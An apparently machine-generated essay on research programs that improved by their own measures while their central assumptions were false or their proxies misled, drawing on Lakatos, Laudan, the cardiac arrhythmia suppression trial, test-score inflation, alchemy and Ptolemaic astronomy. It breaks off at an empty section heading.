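# Research programs that made steady progress while their core framework was wrong

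## Goals, measures and core frameworks

A research program is a line of work that many people pursue for years on shared assumptions. Some programs improved for decades by their members' chosen measures, even though the central assumption was false or the method could not reach the stated goal. Alchemists refined real laboratory techniques but never made gold. Astronomers using Earth-centered models made useful forecasts of the planets' positions for more than a thousand years. Philosophers of science use such cases to study what success shows about a theory. The cases also matter to anyone judging whether a field's improving measures bring it closer to its goal.

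People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. Physicians had a plausible explanation of the danger, which *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* takes from the philosopher Howick: a heart attack damages the heart's electrical system, and the extra beats can then degenerate into fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills. So doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the beats, although nobody had verified that this prevented sudden deaths, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*. The drugs did suppress the beats. The 1989 Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared 755 patients on two of these drugs with 743 on a placebo. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the investigators stopped early, after an average of ten months, because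 the drugs had raised the risk of death 2.5-fold (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

The *goal* is what a field says it is trying to achieve, regardless of how anyone measures progress. Here it was fewer deaths after heart attacks. A *proxy* is a quantity people measure instead of the goal because it is easier to measure, such as extra heartbeats per hour on a portable monitor. The *core framework* consists of the central assumptions that a program's members keep even when a result contradicts them. By that strict definition, the belief that suppressing extra beats would prevent deaths hardly qualifies, since one trial was enough to discredit it and a science's central assumptions are usually much harder to dislodge.

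### Lakatos on research programs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) thought that this stubbornness was often reasonable. Karl Popper, his senior colleague in London, had taught that scientists should propose theories that observation could refute, and drop them once it did. Lakatos replied that good scientists don't work this way. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's laws could not explain, but they kept his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) reports that Lakatos thought they were right to keep it, even though it turned out to be wrong.

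Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation imply nothing about tonight's sky on their own. To make a prediction, an astronomer has to add the positions, masses and speeds of the planets, assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, and much else. If the prediction fails, the laws and the added assumptions cannot all be true, but logic doesn't determine which to give up. Lakatos called the laws the *hard core* of the program and the added assumptions its *protective belt*. Members of a program decide in advance to keep the hard core and repair the protective belt. If a planet strays from its predicted path, they look for an unseen planet that is pulling on it.

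Anyone can protect any idea from refutation in this way, so Lakatos needed a way to tell good programs from bad ones. He looked at the sequence of theories a program produces as its members revise the belt. A program is *progressive* if each new version predicts something that earlier versions did not, and at least some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) used Halley's comet as his example of success. Edmond Halley used Newton's laws to forecast the comet's return, and it came back after both men had died. Lakatos's example of failure was Marxism, whose followers had expected the first socialist revolution to occur in the most industrialized country and explained afterwards why it had happened in Russia.

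At first Lakatos counted a prediction as novel only if the predicted fact was unknown. By that rule, Einstein got no credit for general relativity's exact account of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, because astronomers already knew about it. Lakatos later accepted Elie Zahar's amendment that a known fact can also count if nobody designed the theory's hard core to explain it. A *novel prediction* is therefore a correct prediction of something that nobody used to build or adjust the theory.

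The criterion gave a misleading result even when its inventor, Lakatos, helped apply it. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with him, argued that the program explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn documented large rises in IQ scores from one generation to the next within the same populations. Heredity could not explain these rises, and the environmental program took the lead.

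Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and opponent, argued that this sort of reversal creates a dilemma. If scientists must quit and funders must stop paying once a program is labeled "degenerating", some programs that would have recovered will end, but if the label requires no action, it is hardly a rule. Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the problem as still open. For a reader who must make a decision, it is probably sensible to treat the label as a description of the program's condition at the time it was applied.

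### Laudan's list

Even a progressive program might have a false hard core. Lakatos recognized this problem in Popper's account of science, where a scientist can follow the method of bold prediction well and still have no assurance of reaching the truth. Many philosophers answered this problem by arguing that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true.

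Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied with history. He counted a theory as successful if it had worked in a variety of explanations, had led to confirmed predictions and had broad scope. He then asked whether its central terms *refer*, meaning that something in the world at least roughly fits their description. "Electron" refers. "Phlogiston", the substance that chemists once supposed burning things to give off, does not. His list of once-successful theories whose central terms refer to nothing has twelve entries:

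- the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy
- the four humors of medicine
- the effluvia of static electricity
- the geology of a universal flood
- phlogiston
- caloric, a supposed fluid of heat
- the vibratory theory of heat
- vital forces in physiology
- the electromagnetic aether
- the optical aether
- circular inertia
- spontaneous generation

Laudan's best case is the optical aether, a medium that supposedly filled space and carried light. Physicists used it to explain reflection, refraction, interference and polarization, and drew a startling prediction from it that proved correct. Laudan judged that aether theories did far better in the nineteenth century than the atomic theories of the time, although atoms exist and the aether does not.

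He also argued that a program can do poorly even when its core framework is right. Most eighteenth-century chemists gave up on atomic theory because it explained so little for them. Alfred Wegener's idea of moving continents fared badly for some thirty years before geologists adopted a heavily modified version in the 1960s. A program's record, good or poor, is therefore weak evidence about whether its core framework is true.

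It is harder to say how weak the link between success and truth is. Laudan chose the examples on his list, and he conceded that a proper test would require a much wider search of the historical record. The examples also vary in how successful they were. It is difficult to name a surprising prediction that the theory of humors got right, and a stricter standard of success, such as Zahar's, would shorten the list considerably. Hardin and Rosenberg replied in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982) that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms refer to nothing. One could hold, for example, that aether theorists were right that light behaves as a wave and wrong only about what carries it. Some theories on the list would then count as approximately true, but only under a rather loose standard of approximate truth.

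### Three ways to be wrong

Calling a program wrong may mean that its theory is false, that its method cannot reach the goal, or that its measure does not track the goal. A program can have any one of these faults without the others.

The theory behind Earth-centered astronomy was false, but Ball (2015) points out in *Throwing the book at bad ideas* that for centuries it more or less met the usual criteria for a good theory, because it accounted for the observations and had some predictive power. Its falsity did little harm to someone who wanted to know where Mars would be next spring, but it gave the wrong answer to anyone who wanted to know how the heavens are arranged. Since the same gains can serve one goal and not another, the goal has to be stated before progress is measured.

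Rudolf Carnap's work on inductive logic illustrates the second fault, at least as Lakatos told the story. Carnap wanted to show how evidence lends a scientific theory a definite degree of support. The attempt threw up sub-problems. He and his followers solved some of them, the rest generated further sub-problems, and the program looked busy throughout. It ended in technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. Lakatos did not need to find a false theorem anywhere in this. His complaint was that the solved problems had drifted away from the original one, until people were solving only difficulties that they had themselves created. (He allowed that drift is no fault when the new problem is more interesting than the old. He was also taking Popper's side in a long quarrel with Carnap, and others scored it differently.)

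The heart drugs are an almost pure example of the third fault. They suppressed extra beats, and extra beats really were a warning sign of sudden death. The mistake was to infer that because patients with fewer extra beats died less often, removing extra beats would reduce deaths. A proxy can predict an outcome very well even when changing the proxy does not improve the outcome, or makes it worse.

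A field's gains can be real and valuable even if its theory is false, so the gains don't prove the theory. Disputes about whether a field is making progress often arise because one side is judging the theory and the other is judging the results.

### Splitting a gain in score

The third fault comes in degrees, and simple arithmetic helps to measure it:

gain in score = gain in the ability wanted + gain specific to the test

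Suppose a class averages 60 out of 100 on a test, prepares for a year, and then averages 90. An examiner rewrites the questions to cover the same material at the same difficulty. The class would have averaged 60 on the rewritten questions at the start, and it now averages 75. Only 15 points of the 30-point gain carried over, so half of the gain was specific to the original questions. The comparison has to be between gains, not final scores. If the rewritten questions had been harder, and the class had gone from 50 to 65 on them, the answer would be the same.

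Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, came close to running this experiment in a large, poor, urban school district in the United States. The district used one commercial test until 1986 and then switched to another. It published results as grade equivalents, on which 3.7 is the national midpoint for third-graders in spring and each tenth is a month of schooling. In mathematics, the median school fell from 4.25 on the old test to 3.7 on the new one, then climbed to 4.3 by 1990. This apparent recovery did not show up on the old test when the researchers gave it again in 1990, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, or 3.7 after they adjusted for more recent national norms. That matched the district's first score on the new test, before teachers had grown used to it.

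This evidence suggests that most of the rise in scores was specific to the test. Lack of effort on a test without consequences is an unlikely explanation, because pupils who took a parallel form of the district's current test, also without consequences, scored within a month of their official results. The fall from 4.25 to 3.83 may not mean that pupils knew less mathematics than in 1986. The earlier score was presumably also inflated by preparation for that particular test, and the effect faded when teachers stopped preparing pupils for it. The reading results were less clear, because in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests.

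The discrepancy also appears nationally, though it is smaller. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compare US states' own tests with a federal test that is low-stakes for schools, and estimate that the state tests overstate progress by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. They caution that two tests may cover partly different skills, in which case some of the gap is real learning that the second test misses. This applies to every use of the formula, so the split is meaningful only after researchers specify which ability they want to measure.

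AI researchers face the same problem when they compare systems on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, consists of issues to resolve in software projects. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that the score alone does not show how much of a high result comes from skill that transfers to other coding work, from fitting to the benchmark's format, or from *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data.

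The test-specific part of the gain may be small, however. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' estimated capability on benchmarks that developers optimize for with their estimated capability on other benchmarks. The difference was 0.12 units, which is less than three months of progress at the models' rate of about 0.55 units a year, and random splits of the benchmarks gave gaps nearly as big. Because both groups were made up of benchmarks, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain carries over to other work.

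### Six tests

Four of the following tests come from the histories of alchemy, epicycle astronomy, early machine translation and expert systems, in that order. The transfer test comes from the arithmetic of scores, and the test of novel predictions comes from Lakatos and Zahar.

- *A direct test of the goal.* Has anyone checked the goal itself, as the heart trial did by counting deaths?
- *The number of adjustable parameters.* How many numbers in the model do its builders set by fitting it to observations? The more there are, the less a good fit counts in favor of the theory.
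- *Unselected material.* Does the system work on cases that its builders neither chose nor saw beforehand?
- *The cost of each further gain.* Does every new improvement take more labor or money than the one before? This bears mainly on whether the method can reach the goal.
- *Transfer.* Do gains on the measured tasks carry over to tasks outside the test?
- *Novel predictions.* Has anyone used the theory to predict, correctly, something that played no part in building or adjusting it?

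## Testing the goal itself: alchemy and the assay of gold

Gold-making, or *chrysopoeia*, took shape in Greco-Roman Egypt, probably in the third century, and a few chemists were still attempting it in Paris in the 1850s. For most of that time, an assayer with a small furnace could find out whether a piece of yellow metal was gold. Few fields have had such an easy test of their goal. The gold-makers' metal failed it for some fifteen centuries, but they carried on, often for respectable reasons.

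### Why transmutation seemed possible

Aristotle taught that everything on Earth consists of four elements, each with two qualities. In his theory, water is cold and wet and air is hot and wet, so water becomes air when heat replaces its cold, which is roughly what seems to happen in a boiling pot. He also thought that two vapors, one smoky and one watery, combined to form the metals. Moran (2005) explains in *Distilling Knowledge* that Arabic writers later renamed these vapors sulfur and mercury. Alchemists came to believe that every metal was a compound of these two ingredients, that gold was the purest combination, and that correcting the mixture in lead would turn it into gold.

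Miners' experience seemed to support this. Lead ore often contained some silver, and silver ore often contained some gold. Distillations' *Gold, Secrecy, and Prestige*, a review of a book by the historian Lawrence Principe, describes how people took this as a sign that base metals slowly ripened underground into nobler ones. Alchemists hoped to speed up the ripening with the philosophers' stone. Principe's *The Secrets of Alchemy* (2013) points out that ancient craftsmen also knew that vapor from a heated zinc-bearing earth turned copper golden, and that mercury or arsenic vapor turned it silvery. The golden metal was brass, but anyone who thought of metals as adjustable mixtures could see it as progress toward making gold.

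The new science of the seventeenth century did not weaken the idea of transmutation. Many natural philosophers held that all bodies consist of the same matter in different arrangements, which implied that any substance might in principle become any other. Robert Boyle, one of the founders of modern chemistry, was convinced that the philosophers' stone existed.

### How the assay works

Gold and silver barely react with hot air, whereas lead, copper and tin readily form oxides. Refiners have used this difference since antiquity in a process they call cupellation. It leaves gold and silver mixed together, and from the late Middle Ages assayers separated these two with nitric acid, a step known as parting. The full procedure runs as follows:

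1. The assayer weighs a small sample, wraps it in lead and places it in a cupel, a shallow cup of bone ash.
2. In the furnace the lead oxidizes and melts, and it carries the oxides of copper and other base metals into the porous cup. The gold and silver stay behind as a bright bead.
3. The assayer weighs the bead, flattens it and heats it in nitric acid. The silver dissolves and the gold does not.
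4. The assayer rinses, dries and weighs what remains.

If 100 milligrams of alloy leave a 60-milligram bead, and 15 milligrams survive the acid, the alloy was 15% gold. Parting works well only if the bead contains at least two or three times as much silver as gold by weight, because otherwise the gold shields the silver from the acid. When a sample is rich in gold, the assayer adds silver at the start, which doesn't change the final weight of gold.

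The German physician Agricola wrote in his mining handbook *De re metallica* (1556) that miners could use such tests to determine "with certainty" whether an ore held metal. Merchants and mints had used similar tests for generations.

An assay measures how much gold is in a sample, but not where the gold came from. A swindler could hide gold under a false bottom in the crucible, or inside a hollow rod used for stirring. An honest chemist could start with silver that already contained a little gold. A fair test of transmutation therefore requires two assays:

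gold made = gold in the products − gold in the ingredients

The subtraction exposes a common practice called "doubling" gold. Moran describes how alchemists mixed gold with silver and copper in proportions that kept the color and density close to those of gold. Ten grams of gold and four of other metals make fourteen grams of yellow metal that could pass for gold by color and density, which are only proxies for it. Cupellation and parting leave the original ten grams of gold, so the gain is zero.

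### What alchemists did and did not achieve

No gold-maker ever published a procedure that let other people make gold from ingredients containing none. Some reports of success are hard to dismiss as simple lies. The Dutch physician Johann Friedrich Helvetius reported that a stranger's powder had produced gold at his house in The Hague in 1666, and that a goldsmith had tested and approved the metal. But neither he nor anyone else could repeat the result. The modern explanation is that lead and gold are distinct elements, with 82 and 79 protons in their nuclei, and no furnace or acid can change the number of protons.

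Alchemists did make progress in other areas. They distilled wine repeatedly through a cooled coil to obtain strong alcohol, which dissolves resins and oils that water does not. They prepared nitric and sulfuric acids, and a mixture of acids that dissolves even gold. They also helped develop assaying, the test that their supposed gold failed. Herbert Hoover, the mining engineer and later US president who translated Agricola, complained of their "gibberish", but remarked in a note to Agricola that their texts contain the foundation of many assay methods.

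Alchemists also learned to weigh what went into a reaction and what came out. William Newman and Lawrence Principe trace this practice in *Alchemy Tried in the Fire* (2002; reviewed in American Scientist, 2003), using the laboratory notebooks of George Starkey, an American who moved to London in 1650. Starkey took it from his master in chemistry, the Belgian Joan Baptista van Helmont, who maintained that weight is always conserved. It passed from Starkey to Wilhelm Homberg in Paris, and Newman and Principe suggest that Antoine Lavoisier, who usually gets the credit, learned it from Homberg's work. Starkey also taught the young Boyle, who rarely acknowledged it and more than once presented Starkey's results as his own.

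Two further discoveries came out of attempts to make gold. In 1669 Hennig Brand of Hamburg, who was looking for the philosophers' stone in urine, boiled down large quantities of it, heated the residue strongly and obtained phosphorus, a waxy solid that glowed in the dark. A generation later Augustus the Strong, ruler of Saxony, confined the young alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger to make him produce gold. Böttger made none, but with the scholar Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus he worked out how to make hard white porcelain, which Europeans had until then imported from East Asia. Augustus founded the Meissen porcelain factory in 1710.

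These gains were real and some were very valuable, but they did not bring anyone closer to making gold. A chemist in 1700 had far better acids, glassware and balances than one in 1300. The number of substances chemists could prepare kept rising over those four centuries, while the quantity of gold they made stayed at zero. Meissen fits this pattern less neatly, because Augustus presumably wanted gold for what it would buy, and porcelain also brought in money. Böttger therefore did rather well at meeting his patron's goal, even though he never made gold as he had said he would.

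### Why gold-makers kept going

In 1556 Agricola could not decide whether alchemists could make gold. Many earnest writers assured the public that they had done it, but he had never read of anyone who grew rich by the art, and he saw nobody growing rich by it in his own day, although alchemists were at work in many countries. Whether alchemists grew rich was a good rough test for an outsider who couldn't inspect the laboratory, but believers could easily dismiss the result, since a successful gold-maker had every reason to keep quiet.

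Secrecy also weakened the evidence from failed attempts. Starkey wrote clearly in his private notebooks, but in print, as Eirenaeus Philalethes, he used allegories and left out steps and ingredients. A reader who followed such a recipe and got nothing could not tell whether the theory was wrong or the instructions were incomplete. Sometimes the instructions were incomplete. In about 1350 the friar John of Rupescissa described making a snow-white substance from mercury, vitriol and saltpeter. Principe identifies the product as mercuric chloride, which can't form from those ingredients without common salt, and John did not list salt. Either his saltpeter was impure or he held the ingredient back. A chemist who failed with this recipe would have been right to blame it and had some reason to try another.

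Alchemists also had encouraging signs along the way. Making the stone, applying it to metals and multiplying its power were separate operations, each with many stages. As Moran explains, an alchemist could complete one of them and see every color and consistency the texts described, then fall short in the next. The stages served as reproducible, intermediate measures of progress, and a skilled worker could get better at them for a lifetime without having any metal to assay.

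An assay could expose false gold, but it couldn't help a prince decide beforehand whether to finance two years of furnaces, fuel and wages. Nummedal (2008), in *Contracting the philosopher's stone*, notes that princes of the Holy Roman Empire had few obvious means of telling frauds from real alchemists, so they and the alchemists devised ways to limit the risk. One was a written contract similar to those for mining projects. Dym (2010), in *Toward a Social History of Alchemy*, a review of the book, reports that Nummedal found some eleven cases of alchemical fraud in four German principalities between 1575 and 1606. In February 1575 Philipp Sömmering and Anna Zieglerin, alchemists at the court of Duke Julius of Braunschweig-Wolfenbüttel, were executed for several crimes, including deception.

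The trials did little to discredit gold-making itself. Nummedal uses them to show that people of the time distinguished fraud from legitimate alchemy, and convicting someone as a *false* alchemist left open the possibility of true ones. Princeton University Library's *Philosophers or Frauds?* describes a similar distinction in alchemists' own books, which contrasted learned adepts with fools who could not decipher the texts, and adds that there is little evidence of deliberate fraud. In Lakatos's terms, the operator's skill and honesty belonged to the protective belt, so a failure could be blamed on the operator without questioning whether gold-making was possible. Failures were still being explained without giving up the goal in the nineteenth century. In the 1850s the French chemist Cyprien Théodore Tiffereau told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that he had turned silver into gold in Mexico.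 The Academy appointed a committee, and neither Tiffereau nor anyone else could repeat the result in Paris. In 1891 he proposed that microbes had caused the change and that the Paris air lacked them.

Principe (2015), in *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry*, looked for a decisive experiment that ended the pursuit of gold-making and found none, nor any new theory that ruled transmutation out. Seventeenth-century critics were repeating some arguments from the thirteenth. He traces the disappearance of gold-making from French chemistry in the 1720s largely to a concern for reputation. The Académie Royale des Sciences was making chemistry into a profession, and its secretary, Bernard de Fontenelle, wanted it kept clear of a pursuit that the public associated with swindlers. But the Académie's own chief chemist, Homberg, had claimed in print to have turned some mercury into gold. When Homberg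 died in 1715, Fontenelle wrote in his obituary that he had been too capable to aspire to the philosophers' stone.

Homberg's student Étienne-François Geoffroy gave a public lecture in 1722 on the tricks of false gold-makers, including the hollow rod and the false-bottomed crucible. Historians have often credited it with finally ending alchemy. Most of it came from a 1617 book whose author believed in transmutation and wanted to help his colleagues spot cheats. Principe's account is mainly about Paris, and some prominent Swedish chemists were still working toward transmutation in the 1750s. If he is right about Paris, French chemists dropped a false idea for reasons that had little to do with its falsity. In that case, whether a program survives or closes is poor evidence of whether it has passed its test.

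### Was alchemy one program?

Many historians would object to describing alchemy as a failed program with useful by-products. In *Alchemy vs. chemistry* (1998), Newman and Principe show that writers did not generally reserve the word "alchemy" for gold-making until the end of the seventeenth century, if then. Andreas Libavius's *Alchemy* of 1597, which later historians called the first real chemistry textbook, taught assaying and the preparation of medicines, and Libavius also defended transmutation. Many alchemists cared more about medicine than about gold. They regarded distilled alcohol as a remedy, so better distillation was progress toward their goal.

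The objection is a good one, and it rules out saying that alchemy failed. The narrower claim about gold-making still stands, because gold-making had a definite goal and a definite test, whatever else its practitioners were doing. The objection also weakens the idea that the useful work can be separated from the false belief. Starkey became a careful experimenter while looking for the stone, and Homberg built much of his textbook around experiments with a special mercury that he thought was essential to making the stone. Some of the gains, though nobody can say how many, would probably have come anyway, since miners needed assays and physicians needed drugs.

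### Gold from nuclear reactions

The long run of failures was strong evidence against chemical methods but much weaker evidence against the goal, which turned out to be reachable. In 1940 physicists at Harvard produced gold by bombarding mercury with fast neutrons. In 2025 the team that runs ALICE, a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, published measurements of gold production from lead in *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb-Pb collisions at √sNN=5.02 TeV* (2024). When two lead nuclei pass very close at nearly the speed of light, the electromagnetic field of one can knock protons out of the other. A lead nucleus that loses three protons becomes gold.

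According to CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, lead nuclei turn into gold up to about 89,000 times a second at the ALICE collision point. Between 2015 and 2018, the collider's four main experiments made about 86 billion gold nuclei, weighing 29 trillionths of a gram in total. The current run had yielded almost twice as much by May 2025. An assayer could not have tested this gold. The ALICE team infers its presence by counting the protons and neutrons that fly off, and Jowett (2025), in *Alchemy by pure light*, reports that most of the nuclei are unstable forms of gold and smash into the beam pipe or other equipment within tens of milliseconds. Jowett also notes that the purified lead in CERN's ion source costs more by weight than gold.

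Larger quantities exist only in simulations so far. In *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (2025), Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi of the company Marathon Fusion modeled a fusion reactor with mercury in the layer around its core. A fast neutron from the fusion reaction knocks another neutron out of a mercury-198 nucleus, leaving mercury-197, which decays within days into ordinary, stable gold. They calculate a yield of about two tonnes a year for each gigawatt of heat. *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors* (2026) estimates that a plant of that size releases about 3.6 × 10²⁰ neutrons a second, so the yield is roughly one gold atom for every two neutrons. The scheme depends on a working fusion power plant, which nobody has yet built. Alchemists favored mercury too, but they could not have known that it suits this process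 because its nucleus has 80 protons, one more than gold's.

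## Checking how far a model can be adjusted: epicycle astronomy

Unlike gold-makers, who never produced any gold, astronomers who placed the Earth at the center of the universe could forecast, years ahead, roughly where Mars would appear among the stars. Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, gave their theory its lasting form in the *Almagest*, and astronomers were still publishing forecasts based on it in the 1550s. The theory's core framework consisted of two false assumptions, that the Earth stands still and that every motion in the heavens is a combination of circular motions.

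One might suspect that astronomers could make a theory built from circles match any observations by adding more circles and adjusting their sizes and speeds.

### Ptolemy's model of a planet

Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 26 months it stops, moves westward for some ten weeks and then turns east again. The drift is faster in one part of the sky than in the opposite part, and the backward loops vary in width. Ptolemy reproduced all of this with four devices:

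1. *The deferent* is a large circle around the Earth. It accounts for the general eastward drift.
2. *The epicycle* is a smaller circle whose center travels along the deferent. The planet moves around the epicycle. On the side nearest the Earth it moves westward faster than the epicycle's center moves eastward, so it appears to go backward.
3. *The eccentric* is a deferent whose center lies a little to one side of the Earth. The planet seems to drift more slowly when it is on the far side.
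4. *The equant* is a point on the other side of the deferent's center, as far from the center as the Earth is. The epicycle's center speeds up and slows down in such a way that an observer at the equant would see it turn at a constant rate.

The fourth device, the equant, let Ptolemy reproduce the uneven drift without exaggerating the changes in the planet's distance. An eccentric deferent with a large enough offset can reproduce the drift on its own, but Fitzpatrick (2010) calculates that the planet's distance then varies twice as much as it should. Distance determines how large the epicycle looks from the Earth, and so how wide the backward loops are. With the equant, Ptolemy could halve the offset and produce the rest of the unevenness through real changes of speed.

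For an outer planet such as Mars, as Fitzpatrick explains in *Ptolemy's Model of the Solar System* (2010), the deferent represents the planet's orbit around the Sun and the epicycle represents the Earth's. Ptolemy made the radius of Mars's epicycle 0.658 times that of its deferent, which is close to the actual ratio of 0.656 between the sizes of the Earth's orbit and Mars's.

### What enough circles can do

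Mathematicians can write a position in a plane as a single complex number, z = x + iy. A point that moves around a circle at constant speed then has the position a·exp(iωt), where t is time. An epicycle adds a second term of the same kind, an epicycle on the epicycle adds a third, and n circles give

z(t) = a₁ exp(iω₁t) + a₂ exp(iω₂t) + … + aₙ exp(iωₙt)

Each a sets the radius and starting angle of one circle, and each ω sets its speed and direction, so every circle has three adjustable parameters. When all the speeds are whole-number multiples of one basic speed, the sum is a finite Fourier series, the standard tool for building a complicated repeating signal out of simple ones.

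In *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960), the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson used this to prove that combined circles can approximate any repeating path that has no gaps and a finite length. However small the margin of error, some finite number of circles will keep the planet within that margin of the path at all times. Hanson drew a triangular orbit and a square one, which startled several historians and philosophers he knew.

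Such a fit proves little. Suppose an astronomer sees a planet at z₀ and, half a period later, at z₁. A fixed offset of (z₀ + z₁)/2 plus one circle with a = (z₀ − z₁)/2 passes through both points, wherever they are. With n evenly spaced sightings, n terms are always enough. The astronomer can therefore match every observation exactly without learning anything about whether planets move in circles, and only a further sighting can test the model.

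Ptolemy's own model was much less flexible than this. His longitudes for an outer planet (its positions along the zodiac) depend on about seven numbers: the relative size of the epicycle, the offset of the deferent, the direction of that offset, two speeds and two starting positions. No choice of these numbers will produce a square. Gallavotti's *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* points out that the equant corresponds to infinitely many Fourier terms, so it isn't a finite sum of circles. However, the offset alone fixes the sizes of all those terms. The blog post *From Kepler to Ptolemy 1* (2024) fairly calls it "good math, bad history" to say that Ptolemy was practicing early Fourier analysis.

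Hanson's proof therefore shows what astronomers could have done with circles, but it doesn't accurately describe what Ptolemy did. His model used seven numbers to predict a planet's position roughly correctly for centuries, which is fairly good evidence that something in the model is right.

### Eight arcminutes

Johannes Kepler found out how much of Ptolemy's model was right. In 1600 he began working with the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, whose naked-eye measurements were the best anyone had made. Kepler already believed that the planets circle the Sun, but according to Fitzpatrick's *Kepler's Model of the Solar System* (2010), he first in effect perfected Ptolemy's model in Sun-centered form. He gave Mars and the Earth each an off-center circular orbit with an equant. The resulting model fit Brahe's measurements very well, but not quite well enough.

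A short calculation gives the size of the remaining error. Let e be the eccentricity of the orbit, which is the distance from its center to the Sun divided by its radius (for an ellipse, by half its length). For Mars e is about 0.093. Let M be an angle that grows at a constant rate and is zero when Mars is farthest from the Sun. An observer at the equant sees Mars in the direction M. The Sun is 2e away from the equant, so an observer there sees Mars in a slightly different direction. The difference is roughly 2e sin M divided by the planet's distance from the Sun, which is about 1 + e cos M. Doing the division and subtracting the result from M gives the direction of Mars as seen from the Sun:

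equant model: M − 2e sin M + e² sin 2M

Kepler eventually replaced this model with two laws. A planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. To the same level of approximation, they give

Kepler's ellipse: M − 2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M

Fitzpatrick derives the two formulas in *Model of Ptolemy* (2010) and *Model of Kepler* (2010), but measures from the opposite end of the orbit, which reverses the sign of the middle term. That term is by far the largest correction, up to 10.7 degrees for Mars, and is correct in both models. The models differ only by (e²/4) sin 2M. With e = 0.093, this difference peaks at 0.00216 radians, or 7.4 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), about a quarter of the width of the full Moon.

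Kepler found a discrepancy of about 8 arcminutes, and later wrote that it had led the way to a reform of all astronomy. Ptolemy could not have noticed it, because the observations available to him were, by Gallavotti's estimate, accurate only to about 10 arcminutes. Kepler used Tycho's observations, which were accurate to 1 or 2 arcminutes according to Moore, Smith and Mertens (2026) in *Astronomia Ova*. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Copernican Revolution* (1957), gives a figure of about 4 arcminutes for planets, which is still accurate enough to reveal an error of 8.

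Kepler was also lucky to have studied Mars. The same formula gives a gap of 2 arcminutes for Jupiter and between 2 and 3 for Saturn, which Tycho could barely have detected, and almost nothing for Venus. The gap for Mercury would be much larger, but the planet is hard to observe because it stays close to the Sun. If Kepler had studied Jupiter instead, he might well have kept the circle.

### Adding a parameter to save the circle

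Kepler tried to remove the discrepancy by making the model more adjustable. Ptolemy had put the center of the orbit halfway between the Earth and the equant. Kepler let the center lie anywhere on the line between the Sun and the equant, and called this model his *vicarious hypothesis*.

With this extra freedom, the Sun can lie at an adjustable distance s from the center while the equant stays 2e from the Sun. The last term of the equant formula above then becomes e·s·sin 2M. Setting s = 1.25e makes this term identical to the last term for the ellipse, and the error in direction practically disappears. But s also controls how much the planet's distance from the Sun changes during its year, and this setting makes that variation 25% too large.

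Kepler could check distances by triangulation. Mars returns to the same point in its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is at a different point in its own, so two sightings 687 days apart locate Mars. As Moore and colleagues describe, Kepler could adjust the equant to fit either the angles or the distances, but not both. One more adjustable parameter had given an excellent fit to the angles, but the distances, which he had not used in that fit, showed that the model was wrong.

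Ptolemy's theory of the Moon had the same fault, and people could see it without instruments. The theory predicted the Moon's longitude reasonably well, but only by making its distance from the Earth change by a factor of about two every month. The Moon would then look about twice as wide at its nearest as at its farthest, and it plainly does not.

The observations did not force Kepler to give up circles. Gearhart (1985) concluded in *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* that fairly simple extensions of the circular models, such as one or two extra epicycles, would have been accurate enough for Tycho's data. Astronomers of the time could have done the mathematics. But the ellipse fitted better than the equant orbit and needed no more numbers. Both require a size, an eccentricity, a direction, a period and a starting position. Kepler also wanted an astronomy of physical causes, and he could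 not see how a planet would regulate its speed by an empty point in space.

### Why the false model worked

The equant was one of the most accurate parts of the *Almagest*, though both Copernicus and Kepler disliked it. The Sun occupies one focus of a planet's elliptical orbit, and the other focus is empty. Moore and colleagues show that an observer at the empty focus would see the planet turn at a nearly constant rate, with a ratio of 1 − e² between the slowest and fastest rates. For Mars, the rate varies by less than 1% as seen from the empty focus, but the fastest rate seen from the Sun is 45% higher than the slowest. Ptolemy's equant sits almost exactly where the empty focus should be, so it captures nearly all of Kepler's second law.

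The circle is a good approximation for a similar reason. Mars's orbit is only about 0.4% narrower than it is long, whereas the Sun is off-center by more than 9% of the orbit's radius. Ptolemy's model includes the offset and leaves out the flattening. *Had the planet Mars not existed* (Bracco and Provost, 2009) finds that, to first order in the eccentricity, an equant orbit implies an acceleration toward the Sun that weakens with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law of gravitation.

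None of this would have told an astronomer in 1500 which parts of the theory to keep. The stationary Earth seemed like common sense and the equant seemed like a trick, but the equant survived in Kepler's work. Good forecasts show that a model contains something true, but not which part is true. The same difficulty has returned with AI models trained on orbits.

### How accurate the tables were

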